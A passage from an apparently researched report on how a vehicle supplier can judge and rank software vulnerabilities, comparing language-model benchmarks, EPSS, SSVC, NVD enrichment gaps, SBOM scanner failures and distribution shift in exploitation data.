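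Judging whether a product is affected differs from scoring a CVE in general, where the model reads the public description and predicts a severity or a weakness type. General scoring may not need a language model. Talibzade, Drago and Bergadano (2025), in *On Using LLMs for Vulnerability Classification*, found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 74% accuracy and beat several general-purpose language models. They attribute this to the schematic wording of CVEs, in which a few keywords determine the answer. A CVE record doesn't describe how a supplier built its telematics unit, so keywords alone can't show whether that unit is affected. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, a review of 23 studies, point out that developers train most models on the general task, so a good score on it is weak evidence that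 a model can judge whether a supplier's product is affected.

### The VEX-Bench test

Shi and colleagues, from Purdue University and the software company Red Hat, took their cases from proposed changes to popular open-source projects on GitHub. Each change mentioned a CVE and altered the project's list of dependencies. Five people with experience in software engineering and security then decided whether each project was affected, at about 30 minutes per case. The final set has 75 cases from 35 projects in Go, Java and Python, and the median case has about 273,000 lines of code. Only 22 of the 75, or 29.3%, were affected. In another 38, the project contained the vulnerable code but never called it. The other 15 were safe for different reasons, such as a setting that is off by default.

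People don't find these cases easy either. When all five annotators independently labelled the same 15 cases, their agreement was 0.667 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences, divided up the remaining cases and checked each other's labels. The checkers confirmed 88.3% of the first labels, but they could see those labels, which probably made them more likely to agree.

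The researchers ran nine models three times each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. In the table, precision is the share of "affected" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of affected cases that the model found. The "right label" column is stricter, because a model also had to give the right reason when it called a project "not affected".

| Model | Precision | Recall | Right label | Cost per case |
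|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 72.7% | 78.2% | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 87.9% | 76.4% | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.6% | 68.2% | 76.0% | $0.08 |
| GLM-5.1 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 74.7% | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74.5% | 66.7% | 72.9% | $0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.4% | 75.8% | 67.1% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 53.0% | 66.7% | $0.27 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.1% | 54.6% | 59.1% | $0.04 |
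| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.7% | 40.9% | 58.7% | $0.03 |

In a typical run, GPT-5.5 found 16 of the 22 affected cases and raised 2 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 19 and raised 6. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 89.3% and 88.4%, but GPT-5.5 missed more affected cases, while Opus more often flagged projects that never ran the vulnerable code. For a part that can injure someone, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed case.

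Ordinary scanners did much worse. OSV-Scanner, a free tool from Google, found 77.3% of the affected cases with a precision of 27.4%. Labelling all 75 cases as affected would have found every affected case with a precision of 29.3%. Tools that also check whether the program can reach the vulnerable function helped only a little. Shi and colleagues could test these only on the 30 Go cases, 7 of which were affected. OSV-Scanner with this check found 6 of the 7, but 15 of its 21 alerts were false. Another tool, govulncheck, has to build the project first. It completed only 19 of the 30 cases and found 2 of the 7 affected cases.

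The models gave the right reason less often than the right verdict. In about 11% of cases, GPT-5.5 judged the project correctly but gave a reason that did not match the answer key. A supplier that puts the wrong reason in a VEX statement will watch for the wrong change. For example, if the statement says that a feature is off by default, but the product is unaffected because it never calls the vulnerable function, the supplier will watch for changed settings and may miss a new call to the function. Some of the gap comes from the answer key, which allows only one reason per case. Shi and colleagues re-examined five cases in which GPT-5.5 had cited a setting but the reason in the key was that the program never calls the code. In four of them, both explanations were valid.

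The test also omits most of what makes a car part difficult to assess. It contains no C or C++, the main languages of ECU software, and results varied by programming language. Four of the models had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81.3% on Go and 71.3% on Python. The agents judged each project by its source code and default settings, without knowing how anyone had deployed it.

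### The same error rates on 2,000 matches

Suppose that 100 of the invented supplier's 2,000 matches affect its products. With GPT-5.5's recall of 72.7%, the tool would find about 73 of them and miss 27. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 2 of the 53 unaffected cases in the benchmark, or 3.85%. The same rate across the supplier's 1,900 unaffected matches would produce about 73 false alarms.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
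|---|---|---|
| Affected matches found | 73 | 88 |
| Misses | 27 | 12 |
| False alarms | 73 | 215 |
| All "affected" verdicts | 146 | 303 |
| Precision | 50% | 29% |

GPT-5.5's precision falls from 88.7% on the benchmark to 50% on the supplier's matches, although the model is no worse. Affected cases made up 29.3% of the benchmark but only 5% of the matches, so there are far more unaffected cases to flag wrongly for each affected one. If only 20 of the 2,000 matches were affected, precision would fall to 16%. A supplier therefore can't rely on a vendor's precision figure without knowing how common affected cases were in the vendor's test.

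The better model depends on how many flagged matches the analysts can study. If they fully study 100 flagged matches picked at random, they find about 50 affected ones with GPT-5.5 and 29 with Opus, compared with 5 without the tool. If they can check every flagged match, they find more with Opus, 88 affected matches in 303 checks, compared with 73 in 146 checks with GPT-5.5. Checking a verdict that comes with file names and functions should take less time than a full study, but Shi and colleagues did not measure this.

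These estimates are rough. The benchmark has only 22 affected cases, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's recall runs from about 52% to 87%, and the 27 misses could be anywhere from 13 to 48. The 73 false alarms could be anywhere from about 20 to 240. The calculation also assumes that error rates from open-source Go, Java and Python projects apply to car parts, which nobody has tested.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. At the prices in the benchmark, GPT-5.5 would assess all 2,000 matches for about $2,200. At the human annotators' pace of 30 minutes per case, the same work would take 1,000 hours. That pace is for judging from source code alone, without network diagrams from the carmaker.

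Newer models probably do better than these, but their published results are for a related task, finding vulnerabilities. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveys how well AI systems discover vulnerabilities and prove that they are real. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners. In October 2026, an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro reported vulnerabilities in a production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports proved true. The same model had a precision of 74.6% in VEX-Bench. The agents and the code were different, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but evidently a model's skill at finding flaws can't replace a test of how well it judges whether a product is affected. Suppliers also worry most about missed vulnerabilities, but *SoK* rates systems by precision because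 nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the systems miss in real software.

### A medical device maker's system

Siemens Healthineers, which makes scanners and other medical equipment, has used a language model, with human review, to judge whether vulnerabilities affect its products. Its situation is similar to a vehicle supplier's because its products contain a lot of third-party software, can stay in use for up to 20 years, and can harm people if they fail. *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues, 2025) puts the workload at about 1.7 million evaluations a month across some 1,700 products.

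CVE-LLM, a small model with 7 billion parameters, works differently from the agents in VEX-Bench and doesn't read source code. The company trained it first on 350,000 vulnerability descriptions and then on about 208,000 past evaluations by its own experts. For each new notice, the model receives a description of the product, the components that the notice and the product share, the answers to the CVSS questions and the conditions needed for an attack. It then predicts what the experts would have written: whether the product is affected, the reason, separate comments for colleagues and customers, and CVSS values adjusted to the product. An expert checks the result, and the corrections are used in the next round of training.

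CVE-LLM achieved a micro-F1 of 0.94 in testing and 0.86 on 10,000 evaluations after deployment when choosing between "affected" and "not affected". For a two-way choice, micro-F1 equals the share of correct answers, so about 14% of the verdicts after deployment were wrong. Part of the drop was predictable, because the model was deployed on new notices and new products, while the test cases often involved CVEs that were also in the training data, judged for another product. This overlap arose because the past evaluations covered only 23,000 different CVEs and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets.

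Neither score measures how many vulnerabilities the model missed. With the invented supplier's numbers, a tool that marked every match as not affected would be right 1,900 times out of 2,000 and score 0.95, while missing all 100 affected ones. Ghosh and colleagues do not report recall for the affected cases. The experts gave priority to "affected" verdicts, which is a sensible way to reach real problems early but means that the cases the model missed are reviewed last.

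The model's comments also sometimes left out or made up component names, affected versions and recommended updates. If a supplier copied such a mistake into a VEX statement, the carmaker could wrongly conclude that affected vehicles were safe.

Experts at Siemens Healthineers spent an average of 194 seconds on an evaluation, with a median of 58 seconds, while the model needs about one second. The experts' times are far below the half-hour in VEX-Bench, which suggests that much of the work is routine. About 85% of the customer comments followed a template. A model trained on past verdicts can take over such routine work, but it will also learn any habitual mistakes in those verdicts. Few suppliers could collect enough evaluations to copy the method. At 100 full studies a quarter, the invented supplier would need more than 500 years to collect as many, although its quicker decisions would also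 count toward the total.

### Studies on vehicle vulnerabilities and code

*Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Generating Structured Threat Information for Autonomous Vehicle Vulnerabilities* (Erfan, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn the text of a vehicle CVE into a structured record. The record lists objects, such as the manufacturer, the flawed service and the attacker, and the relationships between them, such as which service the flaw affects. The researchers wrote reference records for 183 CVEs in vehicles, chargers and related systems and compared them with the output of 11 models that anyone can download.

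The best F1 scores were 0.94 for objects, 0.99 for weakness types and 0.63 for relationships. For attack techniques, the best model named at least one correct technique for 68% of the CVEs, but no model named all of them for more than 33%. These results depended on giving the model five similar records as examples. With only the CVE text, the best F1 score for weakness types was 0.65. The examples were chosen partly by weakness type and attack pattern, so they may have revealed some of the answers.

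Language models were good at stating what a flaw affects, with a top F1 score of 0.92, but reached only 0.49 on identifying which component is deployed in which system, the information a supplier needs most. A supplier could use such a tool to fill in the fields of an incoming report, but would still need its own SBOMs and architecture documents to connect the report to a product.

*When to Trust the Map* (2026) covers the similar task of matching 269 automotive CVEs to a catalogue of attack methods against vehicles. Its premise is that a single answer from a language model isn't reliable enough for automation where safety is at stake. The proposed system therefore accepts only answers that appear reliable and sends the rest to an analyst.

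In *LLMSec-AV*, Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman (2026) had models look for new weaknesses in real vehicle code, the C++ part of the open-source self-driving system Autoware. The models did not judge known CVEs. The researchers used later repairs to Autoware to identify 46 places where the earlier code had been weak. The best set-up found 76% of them, but it reported 351 findings in 161 functions, and placing that many findings at random would have caught 38%. Of four conventional code checkers, one found a single weak place and the other three found none.

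Haque and colleagues then tried to confirm 187 of the models' findings by generating small test programs that feed hostile inputs to the suspect code. They confirmed none, because 173 of the test programs did not compile, so the findings may be right or wrong. The researchers conclude that the results don't support using the tool unattended. Both models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a supplier whose contracts forbid sending source code to an outside company could run them itself. The study provides some evidence that language models can navigate C++ vehicle code, but it gives no error rate that a supplier could use when asking a model whether its product is affected.

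### Whether language models should rank vulnerabilities

Affected products still have to be ranked, and researchers disagree about whether language models should do it. An early study, *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), tested four low-cost models, most of them from 2024, on the four SSVC questions for 384 CVEs, using twelve styles of prompt and more than 165,000 queries. The best F1 score was 0.79 on whether anyone was exploiting the flaw, but only 0.43 on mission and well-being. When the researchers ran the answers through the decision tree for a high-risk organisation such as a power plant, exact agreement with the reference outcomes was hardly better than chance (kappa between 0.06 and 0.10). All four models tended to overstate the risk.

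Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. Even a better model, however, would need a description of the organisation to answer the fourth question, about mission and well-being. CISA publishes answers to the first three questions for many CVEs, but not to the fourth, because that answer depends on the organisation. The researchers therefore had to describe a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre to the models. A supplier would have to write such a description for each product.

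Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* reports the results least favorable to language models. The company had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 estimate, as EPSS does, how likely each of 50,000 CVEs was to be exploited within 30 days. A team that could fix 10% of all CVEs would fix about 20% of the exploited ones using GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.7, 35% using Gemini 2.5 and 80% using EPSS. The language models also used only a limited set of values, which creates ties that make CVEs hard to rank, as with CVSS.

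Empirical Security builds EPSS and sells a model of its own, which came first in the test with 95%. It chose the task EPSS was built for, and the language models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. Its cost argument is also weaker than it looks, because the figure of $288,000 a day assumes that a team would have three models rescore 250,000 CVEs every hour. At the same price per CVE, one pass over the supplier's 2,000 matches would cost about $100. The gap between 35% and 80% is still large. A plausible explanation is that EPSS is trained on years of attack records, while the language models had only the CVE data in the prompt and what they had retained from training.

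Some researchers, however, report gains. Ullah and colleagues say POLAR's developers report that the system, which uses language models to prioritise threats, does better than manual triage. Other studies find that models agree more closely with published CVSS scores when they answer the questions one at a time, and that models given context about the threat or the affected system rank vulnerabilities better than CVSS alone does.

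The review by Ullah and colleagues supports the sceptics on predicting exploitation but leaves the other questions open. It describes language models as competitive with EPSS but not decisively better, and few of the 23 studies it covers checked whether the predicted probabilities were correct. Results also changed with the period tested. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) even found that models did better on vulnerabilities published after their training data ended. None of the 23 studies ran a controlled comparison with human analysts or tested whether the models' explanations change what analysts do, and only 7 made code, data or prompts public. Ullah and colleagues conclude that the tools should support analysts, not replace them.

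The review's 23 studies do not include VEX-Bench, and it wrongly says that CVE-LLM learned from NVD assessments. Siemens Healthineers trained the model on its own experts' verdicts. But the review's distinction between scoring a CVE and judging it for one product resolves much of the dispute. Empirical Security tested whether language models could predict which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, and EPSS has much better evidence behind it for that task. EPSS does not assess whether the telematics unit calls the vulnerable parser, and a language model is far better than a scanner at judging that.

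The supplier can therefore use both. With GPT-5.5's rates and 100 affected matches in 2,000, a match that the tool flags has a 50% chance of being truly affected, and a match that it clears has about a 1.5% chance. The supplier can multiply each flaw's expected harm by these chances. Suppose the tool flags the message library and the web browser and clears the network driver in the brake controller. The earlier values of 6, 3 and 10 become 3, 1.5 and 0.15, and the brake flaw drops from first place to last. It stays on the list, however, and if someone publishes attack code and the flaw's EPSS probability rises from 0.1% to 5%, its expected harm becomes 7.5 and it returns to first place, even though the tool has cleared it.

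## What happens when vulnerability data is missing or out of date

The invented supplier compiles little of the data behind its ranking. Other organisations write the CVE records, name the affected products and watch for attacks, and the component lists come partly from the companies that sell it parts. A language model also draws on older text from its training. If any of this information is missing or out of date, a dangerous vulnerability can drop down the ranking or never enter it. Most measurements of these gaps come from general IT, but one well-documented delay, involving the PerfektBlue Bluetooth flaws, concerns vehicles.

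### The CVE record

On 15 April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It had been behind since early 2024. NIST (2026) attributes the decision to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew.

The NVD continues to list every CVE, but its staff now give priority to three groups, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* sets out:

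- CVEs in KEV;
- CVEs in software that the US federal government uses;
- CVEs in "critical software" as a 2021 presidential order defines it, including operating systems, web browsers, remote-access tools and, in specific cases, the libraries that such software needs.

The operating system and browser in the infotainment unit probably qualify for enrichment. The message library in the telematics unit qualifies only if a federal agency or a critical program uses it, and its role in placing emergency calls from cars doesn't count. NIST acknowledges that the criteria may not catch every high-impact CVE. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE, but NIST promises to do this only as resources allow.

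NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to a CVE when the organisation that issued it has already supplied one. Rankings by CVSS therefore depend more on the issuers' scores, and Martinuz and Ceravolo's test showed how much the source of the scores can change a ranking. If the issuer supplied no score and the CVE is outside the priority groups, the record may have none.

A less obvious problem arises when a CVE record changes after NIST has enriched it. NIST used to re-analyse every such record, but now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects the enrichment. Suppose the library's maintainers discover that the flaw goes back to version 1.8, not 2.0, and correct the CVE record. Until NIST notices, the NVD's product data will still start at 2.0, and a scanner that relies on it will not flag a product that contains version 1.9.

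The backlog matters more for cars than for most office software because cars run old code. A telematics unit designed in 2022 is likely to contain libraries whose flaws became public in 2024 and 2025, when the backlog was growing. NIST moved all unenriched CVEs published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, except those in KEV, which it had always enriched.

The number of CVEs has since grown faster than forecast. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a forecast by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco of 70,135 CVEs for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 by 13 November, while another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. At its 2025 pace, NIST could enrich only about two in five of these CVEs.

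VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, adds that more organisations may now issue CVEs, so part of the increase comes from better recording. Cornelißen also reports VulnCheck's finding that the share of CVEs attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%. Even at a steady share, twice as many CVEs means twice as many exploited ones.

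*NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August 2026 how to modernise the NVD with AI and automation, and took answers until 13 October. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes a plan CISA has published for more accurate CVE records. Both efforts may help eventually, but a supplier that buys a tool now has to work with the records as they are.

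Some records are also false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs still reached the NVD, and one of the 55 had a severity score of 10. In a ranking by CVSS, a fake with that score would come before every real flaw scored 9.8 and could take one of the supplier's 100 places.

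### The product identifier

A scanner needs an identifier for the affected component to match a CVE to a product, because it can't do so from a prose description. The identifier must be in a format that also appears in the SBOM. During enrichment, NVD staff add a CPE, a standard name made up of the vendor, product and version. Many newer tools mainly use the package URL, or purl, which software can generate from a component's name and the package manager that distributes it. A purl can't describe hardware or source code that arrives outside a package manager, and vehicle suppliers have a lot of both.

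If the record for the message library has no severity score, the scanner still reports a match. A tool that reads the blank as zero will wrongly rank the flaw last of the 2,000, but an analyst who scrolls down can find it. If the record has no product identifier, a scanner that relies on one finds no match, so the flaw is missing from the list and the supplier sees the same result as for a product with no flaw.

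In *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025) measured how often scanners fail this way. They wrote 16 small component lists with known correct results and ran them through seven free and commercial scanners. Three of the tests directly concern missing identifiers and versions.

| What the component list contained | Scanners that found the vulnerability | Scanners that gave a clear warning | Scanners that failed silently |
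|---|---|---|---|
| A CPE but no purl | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A purl without a version | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| No identifier at all | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Two of the five successes in the middle row came only after the researchers filled in a separate version field. The best scanner, Dependency-Track, handled 13 of the 16 lists as expected and failed on the other three without warning. One commercial service displayed components with their CPEs but never used the CPEs to look for vulnerabilities, so a user could easily believe it had checked them. The same service showed only high and critical vulnerabilities until the researchers changed a setting. Some vendors have updated their scanners since Rosso and colleagues told them the results, and the tests focused on difficult cases, so the table doesn't give failure rates for everyday use.

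Before NIST changed its policy, most records had a CPE identifier. *VulCPE* (2025) found at least one valid CPE in 93.55% of the 244,819 NVD records from 2002 to August 2024 that it examined, leaving about 15,800 without one. It also found CPEs missing from the official dictionary of names. The share without an identifier is probably higher among CVEs published since April 2026, particularly for software outside NIST's priority groups.

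### The component list

The identifier is no use if the supplier's SBOM omits the component. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to embedded software, tested five popular SBOM generators on small programs built for the study in six languages, including C. The generators mostly found components that a package manager had installed. None found a source file that a developer had copied into the project or a C library that the compiler had built into the finished program (static linking).

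Both are ordinary ways of building firmware. The program on a small ECU is often a single statically linked file, written in C without a package manager. If the supplier's engineers had copied the message parser into their own code, all five generators would have omitted it. Bosch, Porsche and Volkswagen are among the listed adopters of one generator, ORT. It stopped with an error on the C tests that used a package manager because it did not recognise a file name that users have to configure. Reichmann and colleagues tested what the generators can detect, not how many components they miss in real firmware.

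Error rates from real projects are available, but for other kinds of software. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), the best tool found 58.5% of the packages in a set of Python projects, and the runner-up found 43.0%. The best tool reported the right version for only 66.6%. A wrong version can be as harmful as a missing component. If the SBOM lists the message library as 2.7 when the unit contains 2.4, the scanner will treat the flaw as already repaired.

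*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reached a much more favourable result. Two generators, Syft and Trivy, reproduced the complete correct list when the researchers supplied lock files, which record the exact version of everything a package manager installed. But the researchers also took the correct answers from those lock files, so the test shows that the generators read the files accurately. It doesn't measure how well they find components that never passed through a package manager. Lock files are worth using where they exist, which in a car is mainly in infotainment and telematics software.

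Losses at each step compound. Suppose 100 vulnerabilities affect the supplier's products. If the component list is complete and 93.55% of the CVE records have a usable identifier, about 94 reach the language model. At GPT-5.5's recall of 72.7% in VEX-Bench, the model flags 68. If the list contains only 58.5% of the components, about 55 reach the model and it flags 40. A test that used only the scanner's matches would measure recall as 73% in both cases, because it would leave out the vulnerabilities that never reached the model. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and uses rates from ordinary software, so it shows how losses compound but does not predict a particular supplier's results.

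A software bill of materials (SBOM) describes one build of the software, so even a correct one goes out of date when the software changes. A supplier may have a dozen builds on the road. If engineers replace the SBOM when they update the telematics unit to version 2.7, the scanner will stop reporting any flaw fixed in that version, even though most cars still run 2.4. The supplier needs an SBOM for every release still in use, possibly for decades.

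### How slowly a fix can travel

The supplier can also lack information that another company already has. PCA Cyber Security, which tests vehicles for security flaws, gave the name PerfektBlue to four flaws in BlueSDK, a Bluetooth package from the German software maker OpenSynergy. An attacker within Bluetooth range who can pair with the infotainment unit can combine the flaws to run code on it. PCA demonstrated this on units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda.

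PCA reported the flaws to OpenSynergy in May 2024, and OpenSynergy began sending fixes to its customers that September. When PCA published its findings in July 2025, about ten months after the first fixes went out, some carmakers had still not delivered the update to their cars. A fourth carmaker, which PCA did not name, said that OpenSynergy had never told it about the flaws.

A ranking tool that reads only public records could not have ranked these vulnerabilities during those ten months. The supplier would have needed a direct notice from OpenSynergy, or from whichever company had built BlueSDK into the part the supplier bought. Publication solves only part of the problem, because BlueSDK is commercial software that customers adapt and build into their own products. A purl is therefore unlikely to exist for it, and the infotainment maker's component list may show only the name of the finished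 Bluetooth module. If so, a carmaker that receives the list cannot connect it to the CVEs.

### Evidence of attacks

Once a flaw reaches the ranking, the tool needs data on whether anyone is exploiting it, and the answer depends on which list it uses. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to KEV between January and 27 November 2026. Zero Day Clock, which combines KEV with several other catalogues, counted 674 in the first eight months of the year. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 for the same eight months, but they included only vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in that period, whereas the catalogues also add older flaws.

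A vulnerability that is missing from KEV may be in another catalogue, or attackers may be using it where nobody is monitoring. SSVC does not distinguish between these possibilities. Its exploitation rating of "none" means that there is no evidence of an attack and no public attack code, so an analyst who searched for a week and a tool that failed to download the KEV list will both record "none".

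Zero Day Clock dates each entry by when a catalogue first listed it, not by when the attacks began, so even a newly downloaded list can be weeks behind the attackers. A tool that refreshes its saved EPSS scores only monthly adds further delay, and could have missed the steep rise in CVE-2025-68613's score during the vulnerability's first month. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and turn them into attacks, which makes these delays more dangerous.

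### The model's own training data

A language model's information can also be out of date because its training data ends at a cut-off date. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, which Al Haddad and colleagues presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, found that language models did better on vulnerabilities published after the cut-off than on earlier ones, even though they had never seen the later ones.

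As in *Prompting the Priorities*, inexpensive models, here GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5, answered the SSVC questions on 384 CVEs. Half the CVEs dated from before August 2023, before any of the models' training data ended, and half from after November 2023, when all of it had ended. The average F1 score across all prompts and three repetitions was 0.393 on the older CVEs and 0.437 on the newer ones. The best combination, Gemini answering the exploitation question step by step, scored 0.77 on the older CVEs and 0.82 on the newer ones.

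Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that this happens because the details of a vulnerability change as people learn more about it. The training data may contain the first report, an early severity score and a later correction, and the model may recall the wrong one. With a new CVE, the model can use only the record in the prompt. They did not test this explanation because the companies that make the models don't publish their training data.

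Their results can partly test whether outdated records are the cause. If they are, the improvement should be large for facts that change over time and small for facts that rarely do. Whether a flaw is being exploited can change, and nearly every combination of model and prompt judged this better on the newer CVEs. But technical impact seldom changes after publication, and Claude 3 Haiku also improved there with every style of prompt. For mission and well-being, the answer came from a description of the organisation in the prompt, so old CVE records should hardly matter. Yet Gemini did worse on the newer CVEs with every prompt, while Haiku mostly did better. Outdated records could therefore explain the improvement on exploitation, but not the other results.

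A simpler explanation is that the two groups contain different CVEs, and the newer ones may have been easier. The answer key may also be less reliable for older flaws. For example, CISA's data lists exploitation of CVE-2019-2861 as "none", although a public archive contains attack code for it, so a model that knew about the code would lose a point for a correct answer. The overall difference could also be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.075, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the calculation treats 144 results as independent even though they share models and CVEs.

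A better test would be to give the same 384 CVEs to a model whose training data covers both groups. If the newer CVEs lost their advantage, the training cut-off would be the likely cause of that advantage. A supplier can avoid most of the risk by putting the current record in the prompt, with its date, and telling the model to rely on that instead of its training data.

### Remedies and their limits

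Using several sources helps with missing records. For example, the Open Source Vulnerabilities database lists affected packages and versions by package manager, so it can supply a match when the NVD has no CPE. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) describes the available sources as fragmented, with different identifiers and ways of stating versions, and someone has to reconcile them. The sources also aren't fully independent, and several may copy the same false CVE, so their agreement doesn't prove that a vulnerability is real. No public database covers a modem maker's private firmware, so the supplier needs a contract that requires the modem maker to report flaws directly.

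The supplier can also record the date or version of every input: when the CVE record last changed, which build the SBOM describes, when the tool fetched the EPSS score and from which EPSS version, and when the model's training data ended. An analyst can then see that a low rank rests on a three-month-old score, and the supplier can set an alarm for stale data. But a recent download date doesn't prove that the contents are current. After NIST's change, a record fetched today may include product data that nobody has checked since the CVE changed.

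The tool needs to record "unknown" separately from "low". Suppose the network driver in the brake controller has a flaw so new that it has no EPSS score. If the tool treats the blank as zero, the expected harm is zero and the flaw ranks last. If the tool substitutes 2.5%, the share of CVEs that attackers exploited in the test data for EPSS version 5, the expected harm is 250 points and the flaw ranks far above the message library, which has 6. Neither probability is based on evidence about this flaw. Showing the probability as unknown is more honest, and the team can use the possible harm to decide how soon to review the flaw.

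Giving priority to every match without a score works only when there are few of them. If 600 of the 2,000 matches had no score, they would need six times the 100 places available. The supplier might reserve 20 places for them, starting with those in the brake controller, but 580 would still go unread. A language model could estimate the missing scores from the vulnerability descriptions, provided the list marks them as estimates.

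None of this reveals a vulnerability that never produced a match, because there is no entry to mark as unknown. To check for such gaps, the supplier can use Rosso and colleagues' method of adding a component with a known vulnerability to a test SBOM, in each identifier format that its real SBOMs contain, and checking that the scanner reports it. The supplier can also count the components that the scanner did not look up. Such a test would catch a scanner that ignores CPEs, but not a copy of BlueSDK that is missing from the SBOM.

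## Why models built on office and server data misjudge vehicles and chips

In the earlier example, the flaw in the brake controller had a 0.1% probability of exploitation. The score could be low because attackers have little interest in such flaws or because nobody records their attacks, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build or test a model and the cases on which it is now used. EPSS was trained mainly on attacks on company networks, but the supplier applies it to brakes, modems and chips. The arguments about EPSS and the test of language models on private code both come from general IT, but several teams have surveyed vehicle vulnerabilities directly.

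### Attacks that leave no record

Most of the sensors behind EPSS compare network traffic with signatures, which are patterns that identify known attacks. An attack on a vehicle part therefore enters the training data only if the flaw has a CVE, someone has written a signature for it, and the attack crosses a network where an EPSS data partner has a sensor. An attack that sends false messages over the wiring inside a car doesn't cross such a network.

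The warning from Jacobs and colleagues about vehicles also applies to any attack that needs physical proximity. Their example is CVE-2022-37418, a flaw in the keyless entry systems of certain cars. A thief can use it in a car park without sending anything through a company's network, and Jacobs and colleagues say they are unlikely to find evidence of its exploitation in their data.

Suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws in office software and 50 of 1,000 flaws in ECUs, but sensors record the exploitation of 40 of the office flaws and only 1 of the ECU flaws. A model trained on these records would learn exploitation rates of 4% and 0.1%. It would therefore rate the average ECU flaw as forty times less likely to be exploited, although the true rate is 5% for both. Testing the model's calibration against the same records wouldn't reveal the error.

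### Spring's criticism and the replies

Jonathan Spring criticised EPSS version 2 on these grounds in a 2022 post for CERT, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Spring had been a member of the EPSS group from its start and was a co-author of SSVC. EPSS described its output as the probability that a vulnerability would be exploited "in the wild". As far as Spring knew, this meant that an exploit attempt had matched a signature on the network of an AlienVault or Fortinet customer that shared its data.

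Only about 10% of CVEs had a signature, so the sensors could not report attacks on the other 90%. Spring guessed that the monitored networks belonged mostly to midsize, English-speaking businesses in North America. He expected the signatures to cover attacks relevant to a similar organisation much better than chance, but thought coverage could be worse than chance for a very different one. He also noted that EPSS fairly consistently gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices.

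Spring concluded that EPSS does not suit software vendors, who often must rank flaws before a CVE exists, or networks that control physical equipment in infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. He did not discuss cars, but a vehicle supplier is a software vendor whose products control physical equipment, so both conclusions seem to apply.

The EPSS developers themselves warn against treating the score as a complete picture of risk. Jacobs and colleagues had more data partners by the time of their 2023 paper, in which they call it plausible that their records represent "all mass exploitation activity". They limit their broader conclusions to network attacks on public-facing systems. This is a fair defence of EPSS for office networks, but it helps a vehicle supplier much less, because an attack on a car may target a single model or require access to the vehicle.

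Empirical Security's *Anthropic is right about EPSS that still leaves the hard part* presents EPSS as global data and argues that a local model, trained on a customer's own equipment, protections and history, is needed to estimate what is likely to be exploited at that customer. The company sells such models. The idea is sensible, but a local model also needs records of attacks, and the invented supplier has hardly any for its brake controller.

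Part of Spring's criticism is out of date. The 10% figure is from 2022, and EPSS version 4 uses a wider range of attack records, though none from sensors in vehicles. A high EPSS score is still useful to a supplier because it suggests that someone is attacking the same code somewhere. Spring recommended using high scores this way. A low score is reassuring only if the sensors could have recorded an attack.

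### What surveys of vehicle vulnerabilities found

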